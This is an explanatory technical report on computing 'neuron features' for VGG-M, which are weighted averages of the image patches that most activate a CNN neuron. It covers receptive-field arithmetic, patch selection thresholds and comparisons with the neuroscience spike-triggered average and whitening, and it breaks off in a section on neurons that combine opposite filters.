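# Neuron features: averaging the image patches that most activate a neuron in a convolutional network

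## Neurons, receptive fields and the images that activate them most

A neuron feature is a single picture that summarises what one neuron in a convolutional neural network (CNN) responds to. A CNN is a program that recognises what is in an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each governed by numbers learned from examples. To make a neuron feature, a researcher runs a large collection of images through a trained network, cuts out the patches that activate one neuron most strongly, and averages them. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues introduced the method in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017). Like many researchers at the time, they complained that CNNs solved vision problems impressively but little was known about the representations inside them.

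### What one neuron computes

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights. In VGG-M, the network that Rafegas and colleagues studied, each first-layer filter spans 7 by 7 pixels and has one weight per colour per pixel, or 147 weights in total. The computer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation, continuing across and down the whole image.

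A last rule turns any negative result into zero. For one position, then:

activation = max(0, *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₄₇*x*₁₄₇)

where the *x*'s are the pixel values under the filter, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the bias.

The sum is large when the image patch under the filter resembles the pattern of the weights. For example, a filter might have positive weights on its left half, equally large negative weights on its right half, and no bias. Its sum is high where the image is bright on the left and dark on the right. If the edge is reversed, the sum is negative and the rule sets it to zero. A plain grey wall also gives zero, because the two halves cancel. A high activation is therefore much more informative about the patch than a zero, which could come from a blank wall or from the exact reverse of the pattern.

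The activations, arranged by position, form a map, which most papers call a feature map. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a first-layer filter in VGG-M has 109 positions across and 109 down, so its map holds nearly 12,000 activations. Some layers then shrink their maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block of neighbours. The next layer takes the whole set of maps as its input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the same sequence for the network they studied, plus an optional step that evens out the responses across maps.

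In this report, a neuron is one filter together with all its positions. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, uses the word in the same way and gives each neuron its own map. Another way to count is to treat each position on a map as a separate unit. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) examines a layer with 256 maps of 6 by 6 positions, or 9,216 units. It treats only 256 as functionally different, because the 36 units on each map share one set of weights and respond to the same pattern in different places. An activation is the number that a neuron outputs at one position of one image.

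### ImageNet and VGG-M

The "VGG" in VGG-M stands for the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues built the network for *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), where they called it CNN-M. It is the medium member of a family of three, between a faster network and a slower one. They trained all three on the part of ImageNet used for a 2012 recognition contest, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing. Some of the categories are very specific, such as "Pomeranian".

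The weights started as random numbers, and training adjusted them step by step to reduce the network's errors in naming the category. Nobody decided what any particular filter should respond to, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

The five convolutional layers of VGG-M contain 1,888 neurons:

| Layer | Neurons | Filter size | Shift between positions | Max pooling afterwards |
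|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 7 × 7 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 512 | 3 × 3 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 512 | 3 × 3 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 512 | 3 × 3 | 1 | yes |

In the three fully connected layers that follow, each unit takes input from every position. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each category.

### Receptive fields and patches

The receptive field is the area of the original image that can affect one activation. It grows from layer to layer, even though the filters shrink. For a neuron in the first layer of VGG-M, it is the 7 by 7 pixels under the filter.

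A second-layer filter covers 5 by 5 positions on the first layer's pooled maps. Neighbouring positions on those maps are four pixels apart in the image, because the first layer moves its filter in steps of two pixels and pooling doubles the distance. The first and last positions in a row of five are therefore 16 pixels apart. Each position has its own receptive field at least 7 pixels wide, so the second-layer receptive field is at least 23 pixels wide. In practice it is slightly wider, because each pooled value draws on several first-layer positions. By the third layer the spacing is 16 pixels, and from there on each 3 by 3 filter widens the field by another 32 pixels. In the fifth layer the receptive field is well over 100 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide.

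Other networks have even larger receptive fields. In the one that Girshick and colleagues examined, a unit after the fifth layer's pooling has a receptive field of 195 by 195 pixels on an input of 227 by 227. The field of a unit at the centre of the map covers nearly the whole image. Near the edge, part of a unit's field falls outside the image and contains no image content.

A patch is the piece of an image that fills the receptive field at the position where the neuron was active. A neuron's top patches are those with the highest activations across a collection of images. In the first layer, a patch has room for an edge or a spot of colour, while patches in higher layers can hold much more. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, which closely resembles VGG-M, the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth responded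 to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. This variation in pose makes patches hard to average, because two dogs facing opposite ways do not line up.

### Earlier ways to see what a neuron responds to

Each first-layer filter has red, green and blue weights, so it can be displayed directly as a small colour image. These images show mostly oriented edges and pairs of opposed colours. A second-layer filter in VGG-M can't be displayed this way because it has 96 weights at each position, one for each first-layer feature map.

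The simplest alternative to averaging is to display the top patches. Girshick and colleagues ran about 10 million candidate regions from images held out of training through their network, ranked the regions by the activation of a single unit, removed those that overlapped a higher-ranked one, and displayed the top 16. Some units matched something with a name, such as human faces, text or red blobs, while one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They wrote, "We avoid averaging in order to see different visual modes". The average of a dog's face and a grid of dots, for example, would resemble neither.

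One weakness of top patches is that they show everything inside the receptive field, whether or not it contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus describe a fifth-layer neuron whose nine top patches seem to have little in common. The neuron responded to the grass in the background, but a person looking at the patches focuses on the objects in front.

Zeiler and Fergus found the grass by projecting activations back to pixels. They first run the network on one image as usual. Then they set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one of interest, and work backwards through the layers. At each pooling step, they put the value back where the maximum came from, using positions recorded during the forward run. They set negative values to zero, apply the same filters in flipped form, and repeat these steps until they reach pixels. The result resembles a fragment of the original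 image, with the parts that drove the activation standing out. As a check, they moved a grey square over test images, and the neuron's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure picked out by the projection. This is good evidence that the projection finds the right region, though they show it for only a few images.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that, except in how it handles the zeroing rule, the projection is equivalent to computing the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to the image, which measures how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the projection does not always work well in networks without max pooling, and proposed a variant, guided backpropagation, which uses the forward run's record of which activations were positive. These methods all start from a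 particular image, so each produces a separate picture for every image that activates the neuron.

Synthesis starts from random noise instead of an existing image. A computer changes the pixels little by little to raise the neuron's activation, producing a synthetic visualization. Zeiler and Fergus trace the idea to 2009 work by Erhan and others. They object that the method needs a carefully chosen starting point, and that a single optimal image gives no information about how far the pattern can vary before the neuron stops responding. The second objection would apply to any method that produces a single image, including the neuron feature.

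Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe neurons with words instead of images. Their method, Network Dissection, scores how well each neuron's activity matches a set of visual concepts (objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours) and labels the neurons that match. By this measure, individual neurons were significantly more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, which gives some support to studying neurons one at a time. But the method can only assign labels from the list of concepts that the researchers have prepared.

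### One picture for each neuron

Averaging mainly reduces the number of images a person has to inspect. The project page for *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* shows the feature of one VGG-M neuron beside that neuron's 100 patches. At 100 patches per neuron, inspecting the convolutional layers would mean looking at 188,800 patches. Averaging reduces these to 1,888 images, one per neuron, and nobody has to choose a starting image or draw up a list of concepts to compute them. A similar method in neuroscience, the spike-triggered average, takes the mean of the stimuli that came just before a nerve cell fired.

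The method grew out of research on colour. Rafegas and Vanrell (2016), in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, studied how a network trained on more than a million natural images encodes colour. They used an inverted version of each neuron's filter, sorted the neurons by the colour axes they found, and proposed an index of a neuron's colour selectivity. Selectivity fell from the early layers to the deeper ones.

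In February 2017, Rafegas and Vanrell, with Luís Alexandre and Guillem Arias, released the preprint that introduced the neuron feature, with one index for colour and another for object class. That October, Rafegas and Vanrell's workshop paper, *Color Representation in CNNs* (2017), added synthetic versions of ImageNet images to the natural ones. Rafegas's doctoral thesis, *Color in Visual Recognition* (2017), presented the neuron feature as part of a general method for exploring trained networks and named orientation and symmetry as further properties to index. The four authors revised the preprint in 2019 and published the journal version in *Pattern Recognition Letters* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2020).

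They claim three advantages for the neuron feature. It combines many patches, so it does not depend on a single image as a projection does. It looks realistic because it is made from pieces of photographs, whereas a synthetic visualization starts from noise. It also supports several kinds of measurement, because a computer can score its colours, orientations and symmetries for every neuron in the network.

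## How a neuron feature is computed

The formula for a neuron feature is only one line long, but a program must first find and rank the patches it uses, and finding them is most of the work. The Computer Vision Center near Barcelona, where Rafegas and Vanrell worked, has published a software package that carries out the whole process. The package, CVC-Color's *nefesi* (short for "Neuron Feature and Selectivity Indexes"), also scores neurons for colour, symmetry, orientation and class. It can use the neuron features to illustrate which neurons respond at each position of a photograph, or which earlier neurons are most closely related to a neuron in a deep layer.

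### The steps

A programmer can compute the neuron features of a whole network as follows.

1. Prepare each image exactly as the network expects it. For VGG-M, the simplest procedure that Chatfield and colleagues describe is to shrink the image until its shorter side is 224 pixels and take a square of 224 by 224 from the centre. Keep a copy of this square with its ordinary colours, because many networks subtract an average image from the pixels before the first layer.
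2. Run the image through the network and read each neuron's map of activations, after the rule that turns negative sums into zero and before any pooling.
3. On each map, find the highest activation and note its row and column.
4. Keep a ranked list of 100 entries for each neuron. An entry holds an activation, the image it came from, and the row and column. If the new activation beats the lowest one on the list, replace that entry.
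5. After the last image, divide every activation on a neuron's list by the highest one. The results are the relative activations. Remove the entries below 70%.
6. For each remaining entry, convert the row and column into a window of pixels, open the image again, and cut out the patch.
7. Multiply each patch by its relative activation, add the patches together pixel by pixel, and divide the total.

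The program can't apply the threshold until step 5 because it has to process every image to find a neuron's highest activation. Some neurons have no positive activation on any image. Rafegas and colleagues call these dead neurons and found many in the second layer of VGG-M. The program should skip them, since step 5 would otherwise divide by zero.

Ranked lists save memory. For VGG-M and the ImageNet training set, they hold at most 188,800 entries, while storing one activation per neuron per image would require about 2.3 billion numbers, plus their positions. For smaller collections, it is easier to store all these values and sort them at the end, as *top_n_script.py*, a script from a separate project on receptive fields, does.

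### One patch from each image, or several

Step 3 takes only one position from each image, even if the neuron responded strongly in several places. This follows Rafegas and colleagues, who rank images by the neuron's highest activation on each one. *top_n_script.py* does the same. The CVC-Color README is ambiguous about this. It refers to the "N-top-scoring images" but defines them as the receptive fields with the highest activations among all those analysed, which would allow several patches to come from one image.

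Taking several patches from one image instead of one can change the neuron feature considerably. In the first layer of VGG-M, a photograph with a sharp, straight horizon could supply 109 nearly identical patches, enough to fill a neuron's list. In the fifth layer, neighbouring windows are 139 pixels wide and 16 pixels apart, so they share 88% of their width. A program that allows several patches from one image therefore needs a rule against overlaps, like the one Girshick and colleagues used when they ranked candidate regions. Taking one patch per image avoids the problem but discards real repetitions, such as the second face in a photograph of two people.

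### From a position on a map to a window of pixels

To cut out a patch, the program needs the size of the receptive field and its location. The size follows from two numbers that it updates at every step of the network: the width of the field, and the spacing, which is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions on a map. A single pixel has a width of 1 and a spacing of 1. Each filter or pooling step then changes them:

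new width = old width + (window size − 1) × old spacing

new spacing = old spacing × shift

For VGG-M the calculation runs:

| Step | Window size | Shift | Width of the receptive field | New spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 filter | 7 | 2 | 1 + 6 × 1 = **7** | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 | 4 |
| Layer 2 filter | 5 | 2 | 11 + 4 × 4 = **27** | 8 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 27 + 2 × 8 = 43 | 16 |
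| Layer 3 filter | 3 | 1 | 43 + 2 × 16 = **75** | 16 |
| Layer 4 filter | 3 | 1 | 75 + 2 × 16 = **107** | 16 |
| Layer 5 filter | 3 | 1 | 107 + 2 × 16 = **139** | 16 |

The widths in bold are the sizes that Rafegas and colleagues report for their neuron features. The calculation gives these widths only if each pooling window spans 3 by 3 positions. Chatfield and colleagues list the pooling in VGG-M as "x2", meaning that it halves the map, and they describe the 3 by 3 pooling windows of their slower network as larger. This seems to imply 2 by 2 windows in VGG-M, which would give widths of 7, 25, 65, 97 and 129. To repeat the calculation, it is safer to take the window size from the model file than from the description.

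The location depends on the spacing and on padding. Padding is a border that the network adds around a map so that a filter can be centred on positions near the edge. VGG-M adds a border one position wide before each of layers 2 to 5. Each border moves the first window outwards by one spacing, which is 4 pixels for layer 2 and 16 for each later layer. By the fifth layer the shifts add up to 4 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 52 pixels. Counting columns and pixels from zero, the window for column *c* of a fifth-layer map therefore runs:

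from pixel 16*c* − 52 to pixel 16*c* + 86

The same formula gives the rows. Column 6 covers pixels 44 to 182, close to the middle of a 224-pixel image. Column 0 covers pixels −52 to 86, so more than a third of the window's width is past the image's left edge.

Such windows are common in the deeper layers. The next table shows how many positions have their whole window inside the image, assuming the software rounds up when a pooling window doesn't fit evenly. Rounding up makes the last three maps 13 positions wide instead of 12.

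| Layer | Left edge of the window for column *c* | Positions on the map | Positions with the whole window inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*c* | 109 × 109 | 109 × 109 (100%) |
| 2 | 8*c* − 4 | 26 × 26 | 25 × 25 (92%) |
| 3 | 16*c* − 20 | 13 × 13 | 9 × 9 (48%) |
| 4 | 16*c* − 36 | 13 × 13 | 7 × 7 (29%) |
| 5 | 16*c* − 52 | 13 × 13 | 5 × 5 (15%) |

Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so the share of top patches that cross the border is probably lower than these percentages. A program still needs a rule for the missing pixels, because step 7 can only add patches of equal size. The README from CVC-Color doesn't give one. Filling the gap with black is simple, but it darkens the edges of the neuron feature. Filling it with grey or with the average colour of the collection shifts the edges towards that colour. A more careful program would leave the missing pixels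 out and divide each pixel's sum by the total weight of the patches that cover it. A program could also reject any position whose window crosses the border, but in the fifth layer that would remove 144 of the 169 positions.

Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023) avoided most of the problem by using only one active position per map for each filter, chosen near the centre. In *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, they computed neuron features for three later networks, VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. They were studying colour, and a colour score computed at that one position differed from the average over the map by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is therefore reasonable for studying colour. It is riskier for shape, because a dog's face at the side of a photograph would never reach the list of top patches.

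### The part of the window that matters

The width of 139 pixels is a theoretical limit, and the pixels inside the window do not all have the same influence.

The number of routes from each pixel to a neuron suggests that influence is concentrated near the middle of the neuron's window. In VGG-M, a pixel in the corner of a second-layer neuron's window has only one route, because it falls under only one of the first-layer positions that feed the neuron, and that position feeds only one pooled value. The centre pixel has 25 routes, because it falls under several first-layer positions, some of which feed more than one pooled value. For a fifth-layer neuron, the centre pixel has more than 19,000 routes and the corner pixel still has one. These counts include all possible routes, but each route has its own trained weights, and max pooling passes on only one of the nine values in each pooling window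 at a time, so the counts don't measure how much each pixel contributes to a particular activation.

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions about the weights, a pixel's influence on a neuron falls off in a bell-shaped curve from the centre of the neuron's receptive field. The area with noticeable influence, which they call the effective receptive field, fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

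In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured the influential area in trained networks. They took the images that activated a neuron most, covered one small area at a time, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then lined up the results from different images and combined them to estimate the neuron's receptive field. The estimated fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in the deeper layers.

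A patch cut to the theoretical size may therefore have a wide margin that did little to activate the neuron. If the influential area is half as wide as the patch, it covers only a quarter of the patch's area. The margin varies from photograph to photograph and tends to average out to a blur (the next section explains why), so a neuron feature from a deep layer can have a clear centre and a vague surround even when the neuron is highly selective. A person who takes the whole patch as the neuron's preferred pattern will overestimate the pattern's size.

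The same concentration makes the border problem less serious than the table suggests. The centre of a fifth-layer window lies at pixel 16*c* + 17, which is inside the image for every column. The pixels that fall outside the image always come from the outer part of the window.

### Which patches enter the average

Rafegas and colleagues average at most 100 patches to compute a neuron feature, and each patch must produce at least 70% of the neuron's highest activation. They describe the cap of 100 as a practical limit.

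They support the rule with ranked activation curves. To draw a neuron's curve, they sorted the images from highest to lowest activation and plotted the relative activation of the first 400. Every curve starts at 1 and falls, steeply if the neuron responds strongly to only a few images and slowly if it responds almost as strongly to the 400th as to the first. They compared neurons by measuring the area under each curve as a percentage of the largest area in the network. For each layer, they plotted the neurons with the largest and smallest areas and some in between.

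The curves were generally flatter in the early layers and steeper in the deeper ones. Their explanation is that nearly every photograph contains oriented edges, but only some contain a face. They saw similar behaviour in VGG-F and VGG-S, the faster and slower relatives of VGG-M.

Because the curves vary so much, either limit would work badly on its own. If a neuron still has a relative activation of 0.95 at rank 100, the threshold alone would admit those 100 patches and perhaps thousands more, so the cap ends the list. If another neuron falls to 0.7 by rank 30, a fixed list of 100 would include 70 patches that activate it less strongly, so the threshold ends the list. The curves support using both a cap and a threshold, but a cap of 150 and a threshold of 60% would fit them about as well as 100 and 70%. The curves also cover a very small part of a neuron's behaviour, since 400 images are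 about 0.03% of the ImageNet training set. A later section discusses the weaker responses that the rule leaves out.

Other methods set the limit by an activation's rank instead of its strength relative to the highest activation. Bau Lab's teaching page *Neuron Interpretation* describes how Network Dissection marks the areas of an image where a filter's activation is in its top 1%. This limit admits far more activations. On the ImageNet training set, a neuron in the fifth layer of VGG-M has about 200 million activations, one for each position on each image, so the top 1% is about two million.

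### The formula and its divisor

For neuron *i*, the formula that Rafegas and colleagues give is, in slightly simplified notation:

NF(*i*) = (1 / *N*) × Σ *w*ⱼᵢ *I*ⱼ, with *j* running from 1 to *N*

*w*ⱼᵢ = *a*ⱼᵢ / *a*ₘₐₓ,ᵢ

Here *I*ⱼ is the patch at rank *j*, *a*ⱼᵢ is the activation it produced, *a*ₘₐₓ,ᵢ is the neuron's highest activation on any image, and *N* is the maximum number of patches. The weight *w*ⱼᵢ is therefore the relative activation. The calculation treats each colour of each pixel separately. For example, the red value at the top left of the neuron feature depends only on the red values at the top left of the patches.

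The index under the summation sign must be *j*, as Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues print it. An *i* there is a misprint, because *i* identifies the neuron, which stays the same throughout the sum.

Dividing by *N* has a side effect. Suppose that a neuron has four top patches, with activations of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and that *N* is 4. The weights are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 (the last patch only just reaches the threshold), and they add up to 3.4. If some pixel has a brightness of 200 in all four patches, then its average should plainly be 200. The formula gives:

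(1 × 200 + 0.9 × 200 + 0.8 × 200 + 0.7 × 200) / 4 = 680 / 4 = 170

Dividing the weighted sum, 680, by the sum of the weights, 3.4, gives 200, which is the weighted average as usually defined. Dividing by 4 instead dims the picture to 85% of its proper brightness, because 3.4 / 4 = 0.85.

The dimming gets worse when few patches pass the threshold but the divisor stays at the maximum. With *N* fixed at 100 and only these four patches, the pixel's value is 680 / 100 = 6.8, which looks black on a screen. With 30 patches and an average weight of 0.85, the picture has about a quarter of its proper brightness. The darkening would be worst for the neurons with the steepest curves, which respond to the fewest images. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents the darkening. Dividing by the number of patches that passed would remove most of it, since the result could not fall below 70% of the proper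 brightness.

The darkening is harmless for some purposes. It multiplies red, green and blue by the same factor, so the hue does not change, and a display program can brighten the picture again. It also does not affect the angle colour index (explained in a later section), which depends on the direction in which a picture's colours vary and not on their overall brightness. The divisor matters much more if a researcher feeds the neuron feature back into the network to measure how strongly the neuron responds, as Rafegas and colleagues did. For example, the activation of a first-layer edge filter with no bias and weights that sum to zero is proportional to the contrast of the image, so dimming the neuron feature to 85% also reduces the activation to 85%.

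### How much the weights matter

With a threshold of 70%, every weight lies between 0.7 and 1, so the strongest patch counts at most 1.43 times as much as the weakest. In the example with four patches, the weighted average gives them shares of 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, compared with 25% each in a plain average.

Weighting can shift a pixel from its plain average by at most about 9% of the full range. If half the patches have a weight of 1 and are white at a certain pixel, while the other half have a weight of 0.7 and are black there, a plain average gives the pixel 50% of full brightness. The weighted average gives it 0.5 / 0.85, or about 59%. No other arrangement produces a noticeably larger shift, and the shift is usually far smaller because strong and weak patches rarely differ so neatly. With the correct divisor, a neuron feature is therefore close to a plain average of its top patches,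 and its appearance depends mainly on which patches are selected.

### Changing the threshold, the number of patches and the images

Raising the threshold leaves fewer patches, which more closely resemble the image that most activates the neuron. In the example, a threshold of 90% would keep only the patches with activations of 10 and 9, and the result would look like one photograph laid over another. Lowering it to 50% includes more varied patches and widens the range of weights to 0.5 to 1. Neither change affects a neuron with a flat curve if the list reaches the cap of 100 patches before activations fall below the threshold.

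Choosing the number of patches involves a similar compromise. An average of only five patches keeps accidental details, such as the outline of one car. These details fade with 500 patches, but the average then includes patches that activate the neuron less strongly and vary more in position and pose, so a pattern that was sharp in the average of the top 50 may blur. A researcher can check how much the picture depends on this choice by computing it with, for example, 25, 50, 100 and 200 patches and looking for patterns that persist.

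The threshold also depends heavily on the single image that produced the highest activation. Suppose that the neuron with activations of 10, 9, 8 and 7 is shown one more image, which produces an activation of 14. The threshold rises from 7 to 9.8, so only the new patch and the one with an activation of 10 pass. The neuron feature goes from four patches to two, even though the neuron hasn't changed. A limit based on rank, like the one in Network Dissection, would barely change.

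A smaller collection of images makes the list of top patches less selective. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues averaged the top 100 patches from 3,000 validation images, or from 1,500 for a collection of flower images. Each average therefore includes one image in 30, or one in 15, compared with one in 12,000 when the top 100 come from 1.2 million images. Their averages probably include many patches that activated the neuron only moderately, which makes it harder to tell whether a vague picture means that the neuron responds to many different patterns or that the collection had too few suitable images.

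A neuron feature depends on the contents of the image collection as well as its size, because averaging cannot show a pattern that the images lack. If tomatoes are the only red discs in the collection, a neuron that responds to any red disc will have a neuron feature that looks like a tomato. The method also assumes that the filter is tuned to the colours of the average patch, a related limitation that Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues point out.

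Their results show that this assumption is hard to check. They trained networks on four collections of photographs, assigned each filter the average hue of its neuron feature, and compared the distribution of these hues with that of the pixels in the same collection. The two distributions had a correlation above 0.60 in three collections. The networks may have learned filters for the most common colours, or the averages may have picked up those colours from the photographs. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because each network learned from the same collection that supplied its patches.

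The flowers were an exception, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.32. Yellow-green was the most common hue among the pixels, largely because of the backgrounds, but more of the filters had hues between orange and yellow, like the flowers. In that collection, at least, the neuron features did not just reproduce the most common colours in the photographs. A more direct test would run one trained network on two collections with different colours and compare each neuron's two features.

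## What an average of selected patches can recover in theory

Neuroscientists have averaged stimuli according to a nerve cell's responses since the late 1960s, and have worked out when such an average matches the pattern the cell responds to. Their results apply almost directly to neuron features from the first layer of a CNN, but are only a rough guide for deeper layers.

### The spike-triggered average

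A nerve cell's output is a series of brief electrical pulses called spikes. To compute a spike-triggered average, a researcher shows a rapid sequence of random images, records the spikes, and averages the images that came just before them. An image followed by two spikes counts twice:

average = (*f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Here *s* is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and *f* is the number of spikes that followed it. Replacing spike counts with activations gives the formula for a neuron feature, with the sum of the weights as its divisor. The main difference is that a neuron feature gives zero weight to every patch outside the top 100 or below 70% of the highest activation.

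Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, analysed the average with a simple model of the cell:

response = *N*(*w* · *s*)

The filter output, *w* · *s*, is the sum *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … over all the pixels. *N* is any function that turns this output into a response, such as one that stays at zero until the output reaches a threshold. The pixel values are differences from the average image, so a negative value means darker than average.

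A first-layer neuron in a CNN fits this model, with *N*(*u*) = max(0, *b* + *u*). The 70% threshold also depends only on the filter output, so it can count as part of *N*. Taking only the position with the highest activation in each image departs slightly from the model, because a patch's selection then also depends on the other patches in that image.

The average recovers *w*, apart from its scale, if the images are spherically symmetric, meaning that any two images with the same sum of squared pixel values are equally likely. White noise satisfies this condition if each pixel value is drawn independently from the same normal (Gaussian) distribution.

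Chichilnisky's proof pairs each image with its reflection across the line through *w*. Suppose an image has only two pixels and *w* = (1, 0), so only the first pixel affects the cell. The images (2, 1) and (2, −1) both give an output of 2, so they produce the same response, and they are equally likely because their squared pixel values add up to the same number. Their sum is (4, 0), which points along *w*. Every other pair also adds up to a multiple of *w*, so the average must point along *w*, whatever *N* is, unless the sums of the pairs cancel one another.

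Chichilnisky applied the method to cells from macaque retinas, using a flickering coloured checkerboard. One cell's average was a bright spot with a weak dark ring around it. Farther out it faded to grey, because brightness changes there were unrelated to the cell's spikes.

Drawing each pixel independently does not guarantee that the average points in the right direction. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues simulated a cell viewing noise whose pixel values were spread evenly between two limits. The average pointed in the wrong direction, and more data would not have corrected it.

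For example, suppose a neuron has weights *w* = (1, 0.5) and no bias, and each pixel is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Its highest possible output, 1.5, comes from the patch (1, 1), where both pixels are at their brightest. With the 70% threshold, the weighted average is about (0.85, 0.71), so the second pixel has 83% of the first pixel's value although its weight is only half as large. Pixel values in photographs are also limited, since no pixel can be brighter than white.

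Schwartz and colleagues note an exception for cells whose response is zero for negative outputs and proportional to positive ones. A first-layer neuron with no bias behaves this way. Averaging all the patches, each weighted by its activation, would therefore recover the direction (1, 0.5) from the same noise, so the error in the example comes from the threshold.

### How correlated pixels change the average

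Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the distribution of photographs is far from spherically symmetric. The covariance matrix *C* describes these similarities. Its entry for two pixels is the average product of their differences from their means, and its diagonal holds each pixel's variance.

If the patches follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance *C*, the average has a simple form. Here *x* is a patch and *u* = *w* · *x* is the filter output.

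1. The covariance between *u* and each pixel is the matching entry of *Cw*. The variance of *u* is σ² = *w* · *Cw*.
2. Split the patch into a part that *u* predicts and a remainder *r*, so that *x* = (*Cw* / σ²) *u* + *r*.
3. The remainder has no correlation with *u*. For Gaussian variables this makes it independent of *u*, so *r* still averages to zero after any selection or weighting based on *u*.
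4. The average of the selected patches is therefore *k* × *Cw* / σ, where *k* is their average output in units of σ.

The average points along *Cw* instead of *w*, and *k* measures how strict the selection was. For white noise, *C* only multiplies *w* by a constant, so *Cw* and *w* point in the same direction.

Take two neighbouring pixels with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the average for three filters at the same strictness, *k* = 1:

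| Filter *w* | *Cw* | σ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 1 | (1, 0.9) |
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) | 1.949 | (0.975, 0.975) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.447 | (0.224, −0.224) |

For the first filter, the second pixel is almost as bright as the first, even though it has no effect on the neuron. It is bright only because bright pixels tend to have bright neighbours. For the same reason, a neuron that responds to a small spot can have a neuron feature with a larger, softer spot.

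In the last two rows, the average for a neuron that responds to the difference between the pixels has only about 0.23 times the contrast of the average for a neuron that responds to their sum. Neighbouring pixels rarely differ much, so even an unusually large difference is small in absolute terms. A faint neuron feature may therefore belong to a neuron that is highly selective for fine edges.

Contrast also depends on the number of images. If each image supplied one randomly placed patch, *k* would be about 4.0 for the top 100 out of 1.2 million and about 2.2 for the top 100 out of 3,000. The smaller collection, like those of Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues, would show the same pattern at just over half the contrast.

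These calculations hold only approximately for real photographs, because natural images are not Gaussian. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek measured the light intensities in a set of photographs and the outputs of an edge-like filter, and neither followed a Gaussian distribution. Very strong edges are more common in photographs than a Gaussian model predicts, so an edge neuron's feature probably has more contrast than the table shows. The remainder *r* is also not independent of *u*. For example, a patch with one very sharp edge is likely to contain others.

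### Whitening and its cost

If an average is proportional to *Cw*, multiplying it by the inverse matrix *C*⁻¹ gives *w* back. Statisticians call this step whitening. In the two-pixel example, it turns the average (*a*, *b*) into:

((*a* − 0.9*b*) / 0.19, (*b* − 0.9*a*) / 0.19)

The average (1, 0.9) becomes (1, 0), which is the correct filter.

Whitening also enlarges errors. Suppose the average comes out as (1, 0.85) because the sample of patches is small. The whitened result is then about (1.24, −0.26), so an error of 0.05 in one pixel has produced errors about five times as large in both. This happens because whitening boosts whatever varies least in the images. Here it multiplies differences between the pixels by 10 and roughly halves their shared brightness. Fine detail varies least in real photographs, so whitening can cover a picture with fine-grained noise.

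The covariance matrix *C* is manageable for the first layer of VGG-M, where a patch has 147 values and *C* has 21,609 entries. A fifth-layer patch has 57,963 values, so *C* would have about 3.4 billion entries.

Sharpee and colleagues tested whether whitening works on photographs when there is no sampling noise. They simulated a cell with one known filter, which spiked when the filter's output, plus some random variation, passed a threshold. They showed it 30 by 30 pixel patches from black-and-white photographs and computed the average from the exact probability of a spike for each patch, as if they had collected unlimited data.

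Before whitening, the average was a broadened version of the simulated cell's filter. After whitening, its overlap with the filter was about 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. The average failed to recover the filter because the images were non-Gaussian and this combined with the cell's nonlinear response. The failure grew worse as the nonlinearity became stronger. This suggests that neuron features may also fail to recover a filter, because their selection rule is much stricter than the cell's threshold, which about 5% of patches exceeded.

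Sharpee and colleagues did far better with a different method, which searches for the filter whose output carries the most information about when the cell spikes. With about 50,000 spikes, the filter they found had an overlap of 0.92 with the true one. The search doesn't require Gaussian images, but it needs responses to many ordinary patches as well as to the ones that activate the cell most. Because the cells were simulated, the results show that whitening can fail badly on photographs, but not how often it would fail in a trained CNN.

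### Patterns that cancel or mix

The results so far assume that a neuron has one filter, but a neuron in a deeper layer can combine several. For example, a second-layer neuron could add the activations of two first-layer neurons with opposite filters, *w* and −*w*. If neither has a bias, the sum is the absolute value of the filter output, so the second-layer neuron responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

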